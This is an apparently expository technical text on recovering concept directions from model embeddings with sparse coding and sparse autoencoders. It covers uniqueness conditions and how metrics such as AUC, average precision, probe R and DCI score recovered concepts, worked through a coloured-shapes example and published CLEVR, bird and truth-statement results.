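The L1 penalty produces exact zeros, as the case of a single atom v shows. If c = z·v is the projection of the embedding z onto v, the best weight u minimises (c − u)² + λ|u|. When c is greater than λ/2, the solution is u = c − λ/2. When c is between −λ/2 and λ/2, the solution is exactly zero. The penalty therefore removes weak matches, but it also makes strong ones smaller than they should be, which is called shrinkage.

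As in semi-NMF, the algorithm alternates between two steps. The coding step holds the atoms fixed and finds a sparse code for each embedding. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The atom step holds the codes fixed, updates the atoms by least squares, and rescales them to length one. K-SVD (2006) instead updates one atom at a time, together with its weights. The joint problem of finding both atoms and codes is not convex, so different starting points can lead to different atoms.

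The coding step can also keep the strict limit K and search greedily. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the atom that best matches the embedding and subtracts the best fit. It then picks the atom that best matches what remains and refits the weights of all chosen atoms. For a red sphere with a = 1 and b = 2, it first picks "sphere", whose projection is 2, and then "red", which leaves no remainder. Squires and Ravikumar note that this procedure finds the exact code only under additional conditions on the atoms.

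Sparse codes can use more atoms than the embedding has dimensions. PCA cannot, because a space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions. The artificial example already has six concepts in four dimensions. A set with more atoms than dimensions is called overcomplete, and it suits superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. However, an embedding then no longer has a single code. Since the three colour vectors sum to zero, "red" is also minus "green" minus "blue", and only the preference for fewer or smaller weights favours the shorter description.

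### Sparse autoencoders

Running an optimisation for every embedding is slow when there are millions of them. A sparse autoencoder replaces the coding step with a trained function, the encoder:

u = ReLU(Wz + c), ẑ = Vu + d.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The second formula is the decoder, which rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of atoms plus a constant vector d that plays the part of the mean. Training adjusts W, c, V and d together by gradient descent on the loss

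|z − ẑ|² + λ Σⱼ uⱼ,

averaged over the embeddings. This is the L1 objective again, with non-negative codes because of the ReLU. An SAE of this kind therefore obeys the constraint of semi-NMF and adds sparsity to it. The encoder needs only one pass, but it may return a worse code than an optimisation for that particular embedding would, because the same simple formula has to serve every input.

Most variants change how the encoder chooses the non-zero weights. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey proposed this in 2013, and Gao and colleagues used it in 2024 for large SAEs on language models. It needs no L1 penalty and so avoids shrinkage, but the user has to choose K, and every embedding gets the same number of atoms, however complex the input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of embeddings, so some can use more atoms than others. JumpReLU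 learns a separate threshold for each atom and leaves values above it unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested sets of atoms, and even the smallest set must reconstruct the embedding reasonably well on its own.

For the nine coloured shapes, the encoder can compute the right answer exactly. With a = b = 1, let W contain the six concept vectors as rows and let c be zero. The projection on "red" is 1 for red objects and −½ for all others, which the ReLU turns into 1 and 0. The encoder can also compute the code that the turned atoms require. For the turned atom between red and green, the projection is ½ for red and green objects and −1 for blue ones, so doubling the encoder's weights gives 1, 1 and 0 after the ReLU. Only the penalty or the limit K distinguishes the two solutions.

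Squires and Ravikumar cite work from 2025 in which the same SAE, trained on the same data from different random starting points, found very different concepts. This is a serious problem for anyone interpreting a single trained SAE, and it raises the question of when a sparse decomposition is unique.

### When a sparse decomposition is unique

The classical answer uses the spark of the dictionary, which *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) defines as the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms, meaning atoms with a weighted sum of zero in which not all the weights are zero. If a code for an embedding has fewer non-zero weights than half the spark, every other code for that embedding has more non-zero weights. Suppose that two different codes, each with at most K non-zero weights, gave the same embedding. Subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2K non-zero weights,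 and the atoms weighted by them would sum to zero. This is impossible if the spark is greater than 2K.

The spark condition makes the codes unique when the atoms are known, but in concept discovery the atoms are unknown too. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that the same condition is enough to determine both the atoms and the codes, given suitable samples. If there are k atoms and each sample uses at most K of them, a well-chosen set of K·C(k, K)² samples determines the atoms up to order and scale, where C(k, K) is the number of ways to choose K atoms out of k. This formula gives 450 samples for six atoms used two at a time, and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for a hundred atoms used five at a time. The paper also proves that fewer samples can be enough if they are random.

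Squires and Ravikumar restate a related theorem from 2006 for an unlimited supply of data. It assumes that every embedding is an exact sum of at most K atoms, that every set of K atoms occurs together with weights that vary continuously, and that the spark is greater than 2K. The true atoms are then the only ones, up to order and scale, that satisfy these assumptions and produce the same distribution of embeddings. The geometric proof starts from the fact that embeddings that use the same K atoms fill a K-dimensional subspace. Any other set of atoms that meets these conditions must produce the same subspaces. All the subspaces that contain a given true atom intersect in a single line, so the other set must also have an atom on that line.

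Their framework makes this theorem one case of a more general one. Any rival explanation corresponds to a transformation from the true codes to the rival codes, and the assumptions about the codes and the assumptions about the atoms must both allow that transformation. For dictionary learning, the only transformations that both allow are reordering and rescaling. Independent component analysis fits the same framework, with independence in place of sparsity.

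An ordinary SAE has sparse codes and a linear decoder, but nothing in its design or training controls the spark, so the theorem does not cover it. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking for identifiability after training. Even if an SAE passed that check, the theorem would not strictly apply, because it concerns perfect fits to unlimited data from a model that satisfies the assumptions, and SAEs reconstruct real embeddings only approximately.

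None of the three assumptions about the codes and atoms holds for the nine coloured shapes. The colour vectors sum to zero, so the spark is 3, but K = 2 requires at least 5. The weights never vary, and only nine of the 15 possible pairs of concepts occur, since no item has two colours or two shapes.

The low spark is a general consequence of centring. When the vectors of an attribute sum to zero, as they do under Trager and colleagues' condition, the spark cannot exceed the number of values of the smallest attribute. For an attribute with two values, the vectors point in opposite directions and the spark is 2, which is too low even for K = 1. The nine composite directions do meet the spark condition, because each embedding then needs only one atom and a spark of 3 is enough.

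The fixed weights matter just as much. If some red spheres were a deeper red than others, their embeddings would spread out over part of a plane, and a single "red sphere" atom could no longer reconstruct them all. The plane of the red spheres and the plane of the red cubes would cross along the red direction, and the proof relies on this intersection. In the example, each plane is reduced to a point, so there is no such intersection.

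These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still be possible when they fail. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that some or all of the original atoms can be recovered from noisy data even if the spark condition fails, the assumed number of atoms is too high, or relatively few of the possible combinations occur. However, attributes with exclusive values severely restrict the combinations, and assuming too many atoms does change the answer for the nine coloured shapes.

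### Six factored atoms or nine composite ones

If a = b = 1, all six concept vectors have length one and every embedding has length √2. The factored solution has one atom for each concept, so a red sphere is "red" plus "sphere", and its code has two non-zero weights of 1 and an L1 norm of 2. The composite solution has one atom for each combination, so a red sphere is √2 times a single atom, and its code has one non-zero weight and an L1 norm of √2, or about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, so minimising the L1 penalty selects the composite solution.

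For any positive lengths a and b, the factored penalty is a + b and the composite penalty is √(a² + b²), which is always smaller because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. With a = 1 and b = 2, the penalties are 3 and 2.24.

The composites don't win because the dictionary is too small to hold all nine of them. The table compares four sets of atoms that reconstruct all nine embeddings exactly with non-negative codes. The third set has atoms for six of the nine combinations and leaves out red sphere, green cube and blue cylinder. Reconstructing red sphere from this set requires adding the atoms for red cube, red cylinder, green sphere and blue sphere, each with a weight of 1.41.

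| Atoms | Number of atoms | Average non-zero weights | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six concepts | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Six concepts, each turned by 60° in its plane | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Six of the nine combinations | 6 | 2 | 2.83 |
| All nine combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

Among the sets of six atoms, the true concepts have the lowest L1 penalty. The penalty also resolves the ambiguity that led Trager and colleagues to require each attribute's vectors to sum to zero, because shifting a shared vector from the shapes to the colours would increase the total length of the two sets. With six atoms, sparsity therefore corrects the main weakness of semi-NMF. With nine atoms, it favours atoms other than the true concepts, and neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity of the codes reveals the problem, because both are as good as they can be.

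This comparison depends on the codes being non-negative. If weights may be negative, as in classical dictionary learning, the six-combination set can build a red sphere as minus a green cylinder minus a blue cube, with an L1 penalty of 2.83. Its average penalty then falls to 1.89, below the factored set's 2, and its codes are sparser too. Composite atoms can therefore beat factored ones even with six atoms. Most people would find this description of a red sphere absurd, but centring makes it possible, and the L1 penalty doesn't measure whether a description makes sense. An SAE's ReLU rules it out by keeping the codes non-negative.

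In a TopK SAE, the outcome also depends on K. With six atoms and K = 2, the true concepts reconstruct everything, while the turned atoms and the six combinations fail because they sometimes need four non-zero weights. With K = 4, all three sets reconstruct everything, and the training objective does not favor the true concepts. With nine atoms and K = 2, the nine combinations fit perfectly, but so do the six concepts with three atoms left over, so the result depends on how training goes. With K = 1, only the combinations fit. TopK works best when K equals the number of attributes, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

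A dictionary can change from concepts to combinations one atom at a time. Adding a seventh atom for "red sphere" to the six concepts lowers the sparsity penalty for red spheres from 2 to 1.41 and leaves it unchanged for other objects. A spare atom therefore reduces the total penalty most when it represents the most common combination. The "red" atom still has exactly the right direction, but its weight is now zero for red spheres, so using that weight to detect red objects would miss the most common kind.

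With more attributes, a dictionary has much less room to grow before merging attributes lowers the L1 penalty. For five perpendicular attributes with three values each, all of length one, the factored solution needs 15 atoms and has a penalty of 5. A full set of combinations lowers the penalty to √5 (2.24) but needs 243 atoms. Many partial mergers fall between these two solutions. Combining just two of the five attributes into nine joint atoms brings the total to 18 atoms and lowers the penalty to 4.41. Each increase in the number of atoms can allow another merger, so a larger dictionary may return more specific directions even though the embeddings have not changed.

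## How recovery is scored when the concepts are labelled

A discovery method returns directions without names, so to measure how well it found a concept such as "red", an evaluator must first decide which of those directions to compare with that concept. This decision can affect the result as much as the choice of measure.

### Matching directions to concepts

The simplest rule takes the best match. If s(c, v) measures how well direction v agrees with concept c, the score for c is

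maxⱼ s(c, vⱼ),

the highest value that any found direction reaches, and the overall result is the average over all concepts. Stein and colleagues report AUC in this way. Best matching lets one direction count for several concepts. One-to-one assignment instead pairs each concept with a different direction and picks the pairing with the highest total, which the Hungarian algorithm finds without trying every possibility. Fel and colleagues used it to pair up vectors extracted from different subsets of images.

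The two rules give PCA different scores on the nine coloured shapes. Under best matching, its best mean cosine for the colours was 0.911 with signs ignored, with one axis along red and the other shared by green and blue. Under one-to-one assignment, the shared axis can count for only green or blue, so the other colour scores zero and the mean drops to 0.622. One-to-one assignment is closer to identifiability as Leemann and colleagues define it, with one discovered score for each true one. But neither rule penalises surplus directions, so a method that returned the six concept vectors along with 10,000 meaningless ones would get a perfect score under both.

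Surplus directions can even raise the score, because each one might match a concept by chance. Suppose a test has 100 samples, 20 of which show the concept, and a direction's scores are pure noise. Its AUC averages 0.5. If the scores of different directions are independent, the best of ten such directions averages about 0.61, the best of 1,000 about 0.73, and the best of 16,384 about 0.78. With 10,000 samples and 2,000 positives, the best of 16,384 would average only 0.53, so the problem is worst when there are many directions and few labelled samples.

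Held-out data removes this advantage. If researchers choose the match on one set of samples and score it on another, a direction that matched only by chance scores 0.5 on average. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on one collection of photographs and evaluated them on another, ADE20K, which has a class label for every region of each picture. They chose between the SAEs using ADE20K's training images and reported scores on its validation images.

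### Cosine, AUC, average precision and F1

The most direct measure of agreement is the cosine between the found direction and the true vector, which depends only on where the two point. A high cosine is unlikely to arise by chance. In 1,024 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions has an average cosine of only about 0.12 with a given vector. However, computing the cosine requires a true vector, which on real data is usually a mean embedding with the weaknesses described earlier.

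The ranking measures need only labels. They sort the samples by their concept score and check whether those with the concept come first. With n₊ samples that have the concept (the positives) and n₋ that don't, the AUC is

AUC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / (n₊n₋).

Average precision goes down the sorted list and, at each positive, records the share of positives among the samples so far. It then takes the mean of these shares:

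AP = (1/n₊) Σ (positives up to this rank / rank), summed over the positives.

F1 requires a threshold above which a sample counts as having the concept. Precision P is the share of samples above the threshold that have the concept, recall R is the share of samples with the concept that lie above the threshold, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, and this choice should also be made on separate data.

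AUC and average precision differ most for rare concepts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images contain a concept, and a direction ranks 90 images without it first, followed by all 10 with it. The AUC is 0.991 because the images with the concept rank above 99% of those without it, but the average precision is 0.057. A person looking at the top 50 images for this direction would not see the concept, so for rare concepts average precision is a better guide to what a person would find.

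### Scoring a "red sphere" atom

How do these measures treat a composite direction? In the artificial example with a = 1 and b = 2, shape has the larger spread. The atom for "red sphere" is (1, 0, 2, 0), and its cosines with the nine embeddings put them in this order:

| Rank | Combination | Cosine with the atom | Red | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red sphere | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| 2–3 | green sphere, blue sphere | 0.7 | no | yes |
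| 4–5 | red cube, red cylinder | −0.2 | yes | no |
| 6–9 | green cube, green cylinder, blue cube, blue cylinder | −0.5 | no | no |

Three objects are red and six are not, so there are 18 pairs of one red and one non-red object. The red sphere scores higher than all six non-red objects. The red cube and the red cylinder each score lower than the green and blue spheres but higher than the other four. The AUC for "red" is therefore (6 + 4 + 4)/18 = 14/18 = 0.778. For "sphere", the sphere scores higher than the non-sphere in all 18 pairs, so the AUC is 1.0.

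The average precision for "red" is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3 = 0.70, and the best F1 is 0.75, with a threshold that admits the first five objects. For "sphere" both are 1.0. So the atom gets a perfect score for "sphere" on every ranking measure, although it represents neither concept alone and its cosine with the sphere vector is 0.89. This is entirely due to the relative lengths. If colour had the larger spread, the same atom would score 1.0 for "red" and 0.778 for "sphere", and with equal lengths it would score 0.889 for both.

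The score also depends on the quantity used to rank the samples. Stein and colleagues use cosine, while Beattie and colleagues use the weight an SAE gives each sample for each atom. In the composite solution, the "red sphere" atom has a positive weight for red spheres and zero for everything else. When the concept is "red", the red cube and red cylinder therefore tie with all six objects of other colours, and the AUC is 12/18, or 0.667. The AUC for "sphere" is also 0.667. With cosine ranking, the same atom can score 1.0 for "sphere" on the same data.

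### Perfect separation without the right direction

A PCA axis can rank objects perfectly by a concept without pointing in the concept's direction. For example, if an axis in the colour plane lies 40 degrees from red, towards green, the projections of the colours on it are cos 40° = 0.77 for red, cos 80° = 0.17 for green and cos 200° = −0.94 for blue. Every red object scores higher than every green or blue one, so the AUC for "red" is 1.0, even though the axis's cosine with the red vector is only 0.77.

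Red has the highest projection onto the axis until the axis is 60 degrees away from red, where green ties with it. Since the colours are 120 degrees apart, any direction in the plane lies within 60 degrees of some colour. A random direction in that plane therefore separates one of the three colours perfectly, unless it falls exactly halfway between two. For PCA, a perfect AUC on this example shows that it found the colour plane, but any other axes in that plane would have scored as well.

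The gap is wider in real embeddings because they have many more dimensions. Adding a component perpendicular to all the data to the red vector lowers the cosine but leaves every projection, and therefore the ranking, unchanged. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. The tilted axis is enough for sorting images by redness, but adding redness to an embedding or removing it requires the direction itself, since moving along the tilted axis would also turn the object partly green.

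### Probe loss, purity and coverage

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal values. Beattie and colleagues fit one for every pair of an atom and a class, using only that atom's weight u. The probe predicts that a patch belongs to the class with probability σ(wu + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and w and b are fitted. Its loss L is the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer), and the atom with the lowest loss is the class's match. They then compare L with the loss L₀ of a probe that ignores the atom and always predicts the class's overall frequency:

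probe R = 1 − L/L₀.

A probe R of 0 means the atom carries no usable information about the class, and 1 means the predictions are certain and correct. Unlike AUC, probe R depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. Limiting the probe to one atom disadvantages methods that spread a concept over several atoms. Beattie and colleagues accept this because nobody can browse features that make sense only in combination. For the "red sphere" atom with zero weight on all other objects, the best probe gives red spheres a probability of 1 of being red and everything else a probability of one in four. The atom's probe R is 0.21 for both "red" and "sphere", so this measure does penalise composites.

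An atom's purity is the largest share of its k highest-weighted patches that have the same label, with k = 16 in this study. The top patches for a "red sphere" atom are all red and all spheres, so its purity is 1.0 whether the labels name colours or shapes. Purity can detect atoms that mix unrelated things but not atoms that are too specific, and patches outside the top 16 don't affect it. In Beattie and colleagues' comparison, k-means had the highest purity of four methods but the lowest mean average precision.

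Coverage is the share of classes for which some atom reaches an average precision of at least τ, here 0.3. It shows how many concepts a method found at all, whereas an average can hide a few excellent matches among many failures. The threshold has to suit how common the classes are. A third of the objects in the nine coloured shapes data are red, so a random ranking would typically reach 0.3 for that class. The same threshold is demanding on ADE20K, where each of the 151 classes covers less than 1% of the patches on average.

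### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI in 2018 for models whose individual coordinates are meant to correspond to factors such as size or position. It looks at the whole set of directions at once. For each factor j, a predictor estimates the factor from the scores on all k directions, and Rᵢⱼ records how much the predictor relies on direction i. With K factors, the disentanglement of direction i is

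Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₘ Rᵢₘ.

It is 1 if the direction helps to predict a single factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The average over directions gives more weight to those that the predictors rely on more. Completeness reverses the roles:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log_k qᵢⱼ, where qᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₘ Rₘⱼ.

Completeness for factor j is 1 if one direction is enough to predict the factor and 0 if the predictor uses all k directions equally. Informativeness measures how accurately the predictors recover the factors. Leemann and colleagues report a DCI score between 0 and 1, and note that a score of 1 usually can't be reached when a model encodes some factors non-linearly.

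DCI suits factors that vary along a single scale, but it gives odd results for attributes with several values. If colour and shape are the two factors in the artificial example, each of PCA's four axes helps to predict only one of them, so disentanglement is perfect. Colour needs two of the four axes, and if the predictor relies on them equally, its completeness is 0.5. The six true vectors also have perfect disentanglement, but if the predictor relies equally on the red, green and blue vectors, completeness for colour is only 0.39. PCA therefore scores higher than the true vectors, even though its axes are wrong. Treating "red or not red" as a separate factor would change these numbers, so a DCI score means little without a list of the factors.

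DCI also requires knowing the factors that generated the data. Photographs of birds have no record of these factors, so Leemann and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation instead. It compares the order of the images along a direction with their order on an annotated attribute, such as how strongly annotators judged the bird's main colour to be white.

### Putting concepts back together

Two measures from Stein and colleagues test whether the found directions combine properly. The compositionality score rebuilds each embedding from the vectors for its own labels, and only those. For a red sphere these are the vectors matched to "red" and "sphere", with the best non-negative weights for that sample. If R(c) is the vector matched to concept c, the score is the average remaining distance,

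(1/n) Σᵢ min |zᵢ − Σ λ_c R(c)|, with c running over the labels of sample i and every λ_c ≥ 0,

so lower is better. This is much stricter than ordinary reconstruction, where a red sphere may use any atom. The distance has the scale of the embeddings, however, so scores for different models or datasets are not comparable.

A perfect score doesn't guarantee the right vectors either. In the artificial example, subtracting a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the data, from every shape vector and adding it to every colour vector keeps the score at a perfect zero, but the cosine between the new "red" and the true one is 0.71. Trager and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making each attribute's vectors sum to zero. On real data, vectors can also lower the error by capturing variation that the labels don't describe. On one of Stein and colleagues' three datasets, ACE and dictionary learning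 both scored better than the mean embeddings used as ground truth.

The other measure is how accurately concept scores predict combinations. A linear model receives a sample's scores for "red" and "sphere" and predicts whether it is a red sphere. Stein and colleagues compute the average precision for each combination, then take the mean (MAP). Because the linear model can give a score a negative weight, a direction that points away from blue works as well as one that points towards it. On the nine coloured shapes, every colour lies at one end of at least one PCA axis, however the axes are rotated. With the right axes, PCA therefore reaches a MAP of 1.0 without recovering the six vectors.

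Good AUCs for single concepts don't ensure good scores for their combinations, so scoring combinations separately adds information. Stein and colleagues argue that if two perpendicular vectors each rank their own concept perfectly, their sum ranks the combination perfectly. Their proof works for comparisons with samples that lack both concepts, but it fails when a sample has one of them. For example, a vivid red cube may outrank a dull red sphere on "red sphere", because its higher score for "red" may outweigh its lower score for "sphere".

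### Low error and stable results

Many comparisons use no labels at all. The stability test by Fel and colleagues was part of one, which covered ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each and scored PCA, k-means and NMF on five measures. These are the results for ResNet50, one of the three classifiers:

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
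| Share of weights that are zero (higher is better) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Difference between vectors from different subsets (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between the distributions of originals and reconstructions (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from a reconstruction to the nearest original (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as the best compromise because it falls between the other two methods on error, sparsity and stability. That is a reasonable choice if all five properties matter, but the table doesn't show which method found the most concepts, because it doesn't compare the results with known concepts.

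Wrong atoms can reconstruct the coloured shapes perfectly, because reconstruction error depends on the space the atoms span together, while recovery depends on the individual atoms. On real data, a dictionary with higher error can even recover more concepts. In Beattie and colleagues' ADE20K test, a Matryoshka SAE left 59% of the variance in its training distribution unexplained and covered 41% of the classes, while a plain SAE left 17% unexplained and covered 26%.

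Stable vectors can be wrong. For example, k-means returns the same nine composites every time, and a fixed list of random directions would be perfectly stable because it ignores the data. Instability is more informative, since two clearly different sets of directions cannot both be the true one. The comparison must account for sign flips, however, because a principal component that only changes sign between two subsets would otherwise count as a large change.

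### Controls for a fair test

Every score needs a comparison with random directions. Stein and colleagues include a set of vectors drawn from a normal distribution, which shows how much of a score comes from the data and the matching rule rather than the method. The random set should have as many directions as the method it is compared with and go through the same matching. Shuffling the labels and repeating the search for matches also helps, because it keeps the method's directions and removes only their connection to the concepts.

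A supervised reference, such as mean embeddings or linear classifiers fitted to the labels, indicates roughly what score is achievable. The mean embedding of the "large" birds has an AUC of 0.847, so an unsupervised direction with an AUC of 0.84 has done about as well as the supervised reference, even though its score is well below 1.0. Another direction may score higher than the mean embedding, which is not built to separate groups as well as possible.

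Methods should also have equal numbers of atoms, which is difficult with PCA because it has at most one component per dimension. Beattie and colleagues gave k-means and the SAE 16,384 atoms each, while PCA had at most 1,024, so PCA had at most a sixteenth as many chances to match each class. Reporting results for several sizes, including one that every method can reach, would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the number of atoms.

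Finally, a test has to state how it treats signs. Leemann and colleagues' definition of identification allows a score to be reversed, and so does a probe with a negative w. Beattie and colleagues also use a sign-free version of AUC, 2·|AUC − 0.5|, to find features that separate butterfly subspecies, which gives 0.8 for an AUC of either 0.9 or 0.1. Cosine and ordinary AUC count signs unless someone removes them. The choice can decide which method wins. This table scores three sets of directions on the artificial example by best match, with PCA's axes in each plane at 15 and 105 degrees:

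| Directions | Mean cosine, signs count | Mean AUC, signs count | Mean cosine, signs ignored | Mean AUC, signs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six true vectors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine composites | 0.671 | 0.889 | 0.671 | 0.889 |
| Four PCA axes | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.880 | 1 |

The composites beat PCA on both measures when signs are counted, but PCA does better on both when signs are ignored, and its AUC then equals that of the true vectors. Counting signs is natural for SAE weights, which are never negative, but it penalises PCA for the arbitrary signs of its components. Reporting both versions avoids having to decide which is fairer.

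## Coloured shapes, birds and true statements: all four methods in one test

Few studies run PCA, k-means, semi-NMF and dictionary learning on the same labelled embeddings. Stein and colleagues did so in 2024 to test their own method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE). Of the four older methods, PCA found the directions that matched the true concepts least closely. But on the coloured shapes, its directions were the best of the four for predicting combinations such as "red sphere". The artificial example explains most of this contradiction.

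### Three small datasets

The coloured shapes came from CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes. Stein and colleagues used 1,001 images, each showing a single red, green or blue sphere, cube or cylinder. CUB-sub contains 261 photographs from CUB, a larger bird dataset. Each bird is black, brown or white and small, medium or large. Truth-sub contains 1,125 true or false statements about animals, companies or inventions. Stein and colleagues embedded the images with CLIP and the statements with Llama-2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta.

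The ground truth for each concept was the mean embedding of the samples with that label. The researchers centred the embeddings first, according to their own summary, DebugML's *compositional concepts*. CUB-sub averages only 29 photographs per combination, so its means are the least certain of the three.

An earlier version of the paper by Stein and colleagues gives the cosines between the class means on CLEVR. The cosines between colours are −0.49, −0.49 and −0.52, so the three colours form almost exactly the 120-degree triangle of the artificial example. The shapes form a more uneven triangle, with cosines of −0.68 between sphere and cube, −0.64 between sphere and cylinder, and only −0.13 between cube and cylinder. Since the three centred means add up to roughly zero, these angles also determine their relative lengths, and the sphere vector must be about 1.3 times as long as the other two.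 The cosines between colours and shapes are all at most 0.19 in absolute value.

Stein and colleagues do not report how many atoms each baseline had or whether they counted a reversed direction as a match, but their detailed results give strong hints about both.

### Cosines with the true concepts

This table gives the average cosine between each concept's class mean and the vector matched to it. Concept Transformer is a network that learns concepts while training on a classification task.

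| Method | CLEVR | CUB-sub | Truth-sub |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.580 | 0.503 | 0.459 |
| ACE (k-means) | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.648 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.673 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.745 | 0.661 | 0.686 |
| CCE | 0.992 | 0.770 | 0.804 |
| Concept Transformer | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.019 |
| Random vectors | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.024 |

Dictionary learning has the best cosine of the four older methods on CLEVR and Truth-sub, and ACE has the best on CUB-sub. But the gaps between ACE, semi-NMF and dictionary learning are small. On Truth-sub, semi-NMF's result has a spread of ±0.052, four times the gap between it and dictionary learning. Semi-NMF's atoms depend heavily on the starting point, so a large spread is not surprising.

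PCA's low average on CLEVR comes mainly from two concepts. The earlier version of the paper lists the cosines one by one:

| Concept | PCA | ACE | Semi-NMF | Dictionary learning | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.723 | 0.598 | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.982 |
| green | 0.825 | 0.564 | 0.678 | 0.652 | 0.999 |
| blue | 0.075 | 0.659 | 0.786 | 0.699 | 0.973 |
| sphere | 0.995 | 0.912 | 0.813 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
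| cube | 0.712 | 0.847 | 0.787 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| cylinder | 0.150 | 0.925 | 0.747 | 0.805 | 1.000 |

The PCA column averages exactly 0.580, the published figure, and the other columns average within 0.03 of theirs. PCA found the sphere almost perfectly but lost one colour and one shape, as it does in the artificial example when signs count. The sphere vector is the longest, so one component lies along it, and the other component in the shape plane must be perpendicular to that one. The cube and the cylinder are on opposite sides of the sphere's axis, so this second component can't point towards both. Given the angles between the class means, its cosine should be 0.73 with the cube and −0.77 with the cylinder. The measured cosine for the cube is 0.71. The cylinder's best match is 0.15, but it would have been about 0.77 if the component had been reversed. Signs therefore almost certainly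 counted for the cosine, and PCA's average of 0.580 lies within the range of 0.408 to 0.644 calculated earlier for the artificial example.

The other three methods mostly found combinations. On CLEVR, k-means has a centre with a cosine of at least 0.95 to the mean embedding for seven of the nine combinations. The other two, red cylinder and green cylinder, have cosines of 0.83 and 0.84, which suggests that they share a centre. This would take at least eight clusters. CCE returned nine vectors on CLEVR, so the baselines probably had nine as well. Nine is enough for one atom per combination, and in the artificial example both k-means and the L1 penalty then lead to combinations rather than concepts. Dictionary learning has an atom with a cosine of at least 0.95 for five of the nine combinations.

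Composite atoms also explain why three such different methods have almost the same average. A red sphere made of a colour vector of length a and a perpendicular shape vector of length b has cosines of a/√(a² + b²) with "red" and b/√(a² + b²) with "sphere". Their mean is

(a + b) / (2√(a² + b²)),

which is largest when a = b, at 1/√2 or 0.707. ACE, semi-NMF and dictionary learning scored 0.728 to 0.745. The small excess can come from atoms that cover several combinations. For example, a centre shared by red and green cylinders contains less colour than a pure composite does, which brings it closer to "cylinder".

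### Good rankings and poor combinations

The AUCs on CLEVR show the same difference between the methods. ACE's best vector for each colour had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, and its best vector for each shape had an AUC of at least 0.998. In the artificial example, where shape has the larger spread, nine composite atoms give 0.778 for colours and 1.0 for shapes. Dictionary learning scored 0.76 to 0.80 for colours and semi-NMF scored 0.79 to 0.84. Both scored at least 0.99 for shapes.

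PCA's AUC was 0.97 or more for all six concepts, including the two it had missed when judged by cosine. A component whose cosine with "blue" is 0.075 is unlikely to rank blue objects well enough for an AUC of 0.972, but a component that points away from blue would do so once reversed. The AUC therefore appears to have ignored signs, unlike the cosine. In the artificial example, ignoring signs, with no other change, raises PCA's mean AUC from 0.833 to 1.

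The linear model that predicts combinations from the scores for single concepts reached these mean average precisions:

| Method | CLEVR | CUB-sub | Truth-sub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| ACE (k-means) | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
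| Concept Transformer | 0.575 | 0.510 | 0.428 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

PCA does well on CLEVR because the linear model can also use reversed components. Composite atoms cause a problem that weights can't always fix. Suppose that, in the artificial example with a = 1 and b = 2, the vector matched to "red" is the red sphere atom and the vector matched to "cube" is the green cube atom. The cosines with these two atoms are:

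| Object | "Red" score (red sphere atom) | "Cube" score (green cube atom) |
|---|---|---|
| red cube | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| green cube | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| red sphere | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The linear model must give the "red" score more weight than the "cube" score to rank the red cube above the green cube, but less weight to rank the red cube above the red sphere. So no linear model can put red cubes first, even though the green cube atom perfectly separates cubes from everything else. The prediction would have been perfect if the evaluator had matched "cube" to the red cube atom instead, so the result for composites also depends on which of several equally good atoms the evaluator picks.

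Random vectors can also score fairly high, so a high score alone doesn't show that a method has found the concepts. On CLEVR, the linear model reached an average precision of 0.568 with random vectors, while guessing would give about 0.11 if the nine combinations are equally common. On Truth-sub, PCA's 0.467 was barely better than the random vectors' 0.461. For the birds, all four older methods and CCE scored between 0.629 and 0.663, too close to rank with any confidence.

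The compositionality score, for which lower is better, does not allow negative weights:

| Method | CLEVR | CUB-sub | Truth-sub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 |
| PCA | 3.684 | 0.472 | 3.975 |
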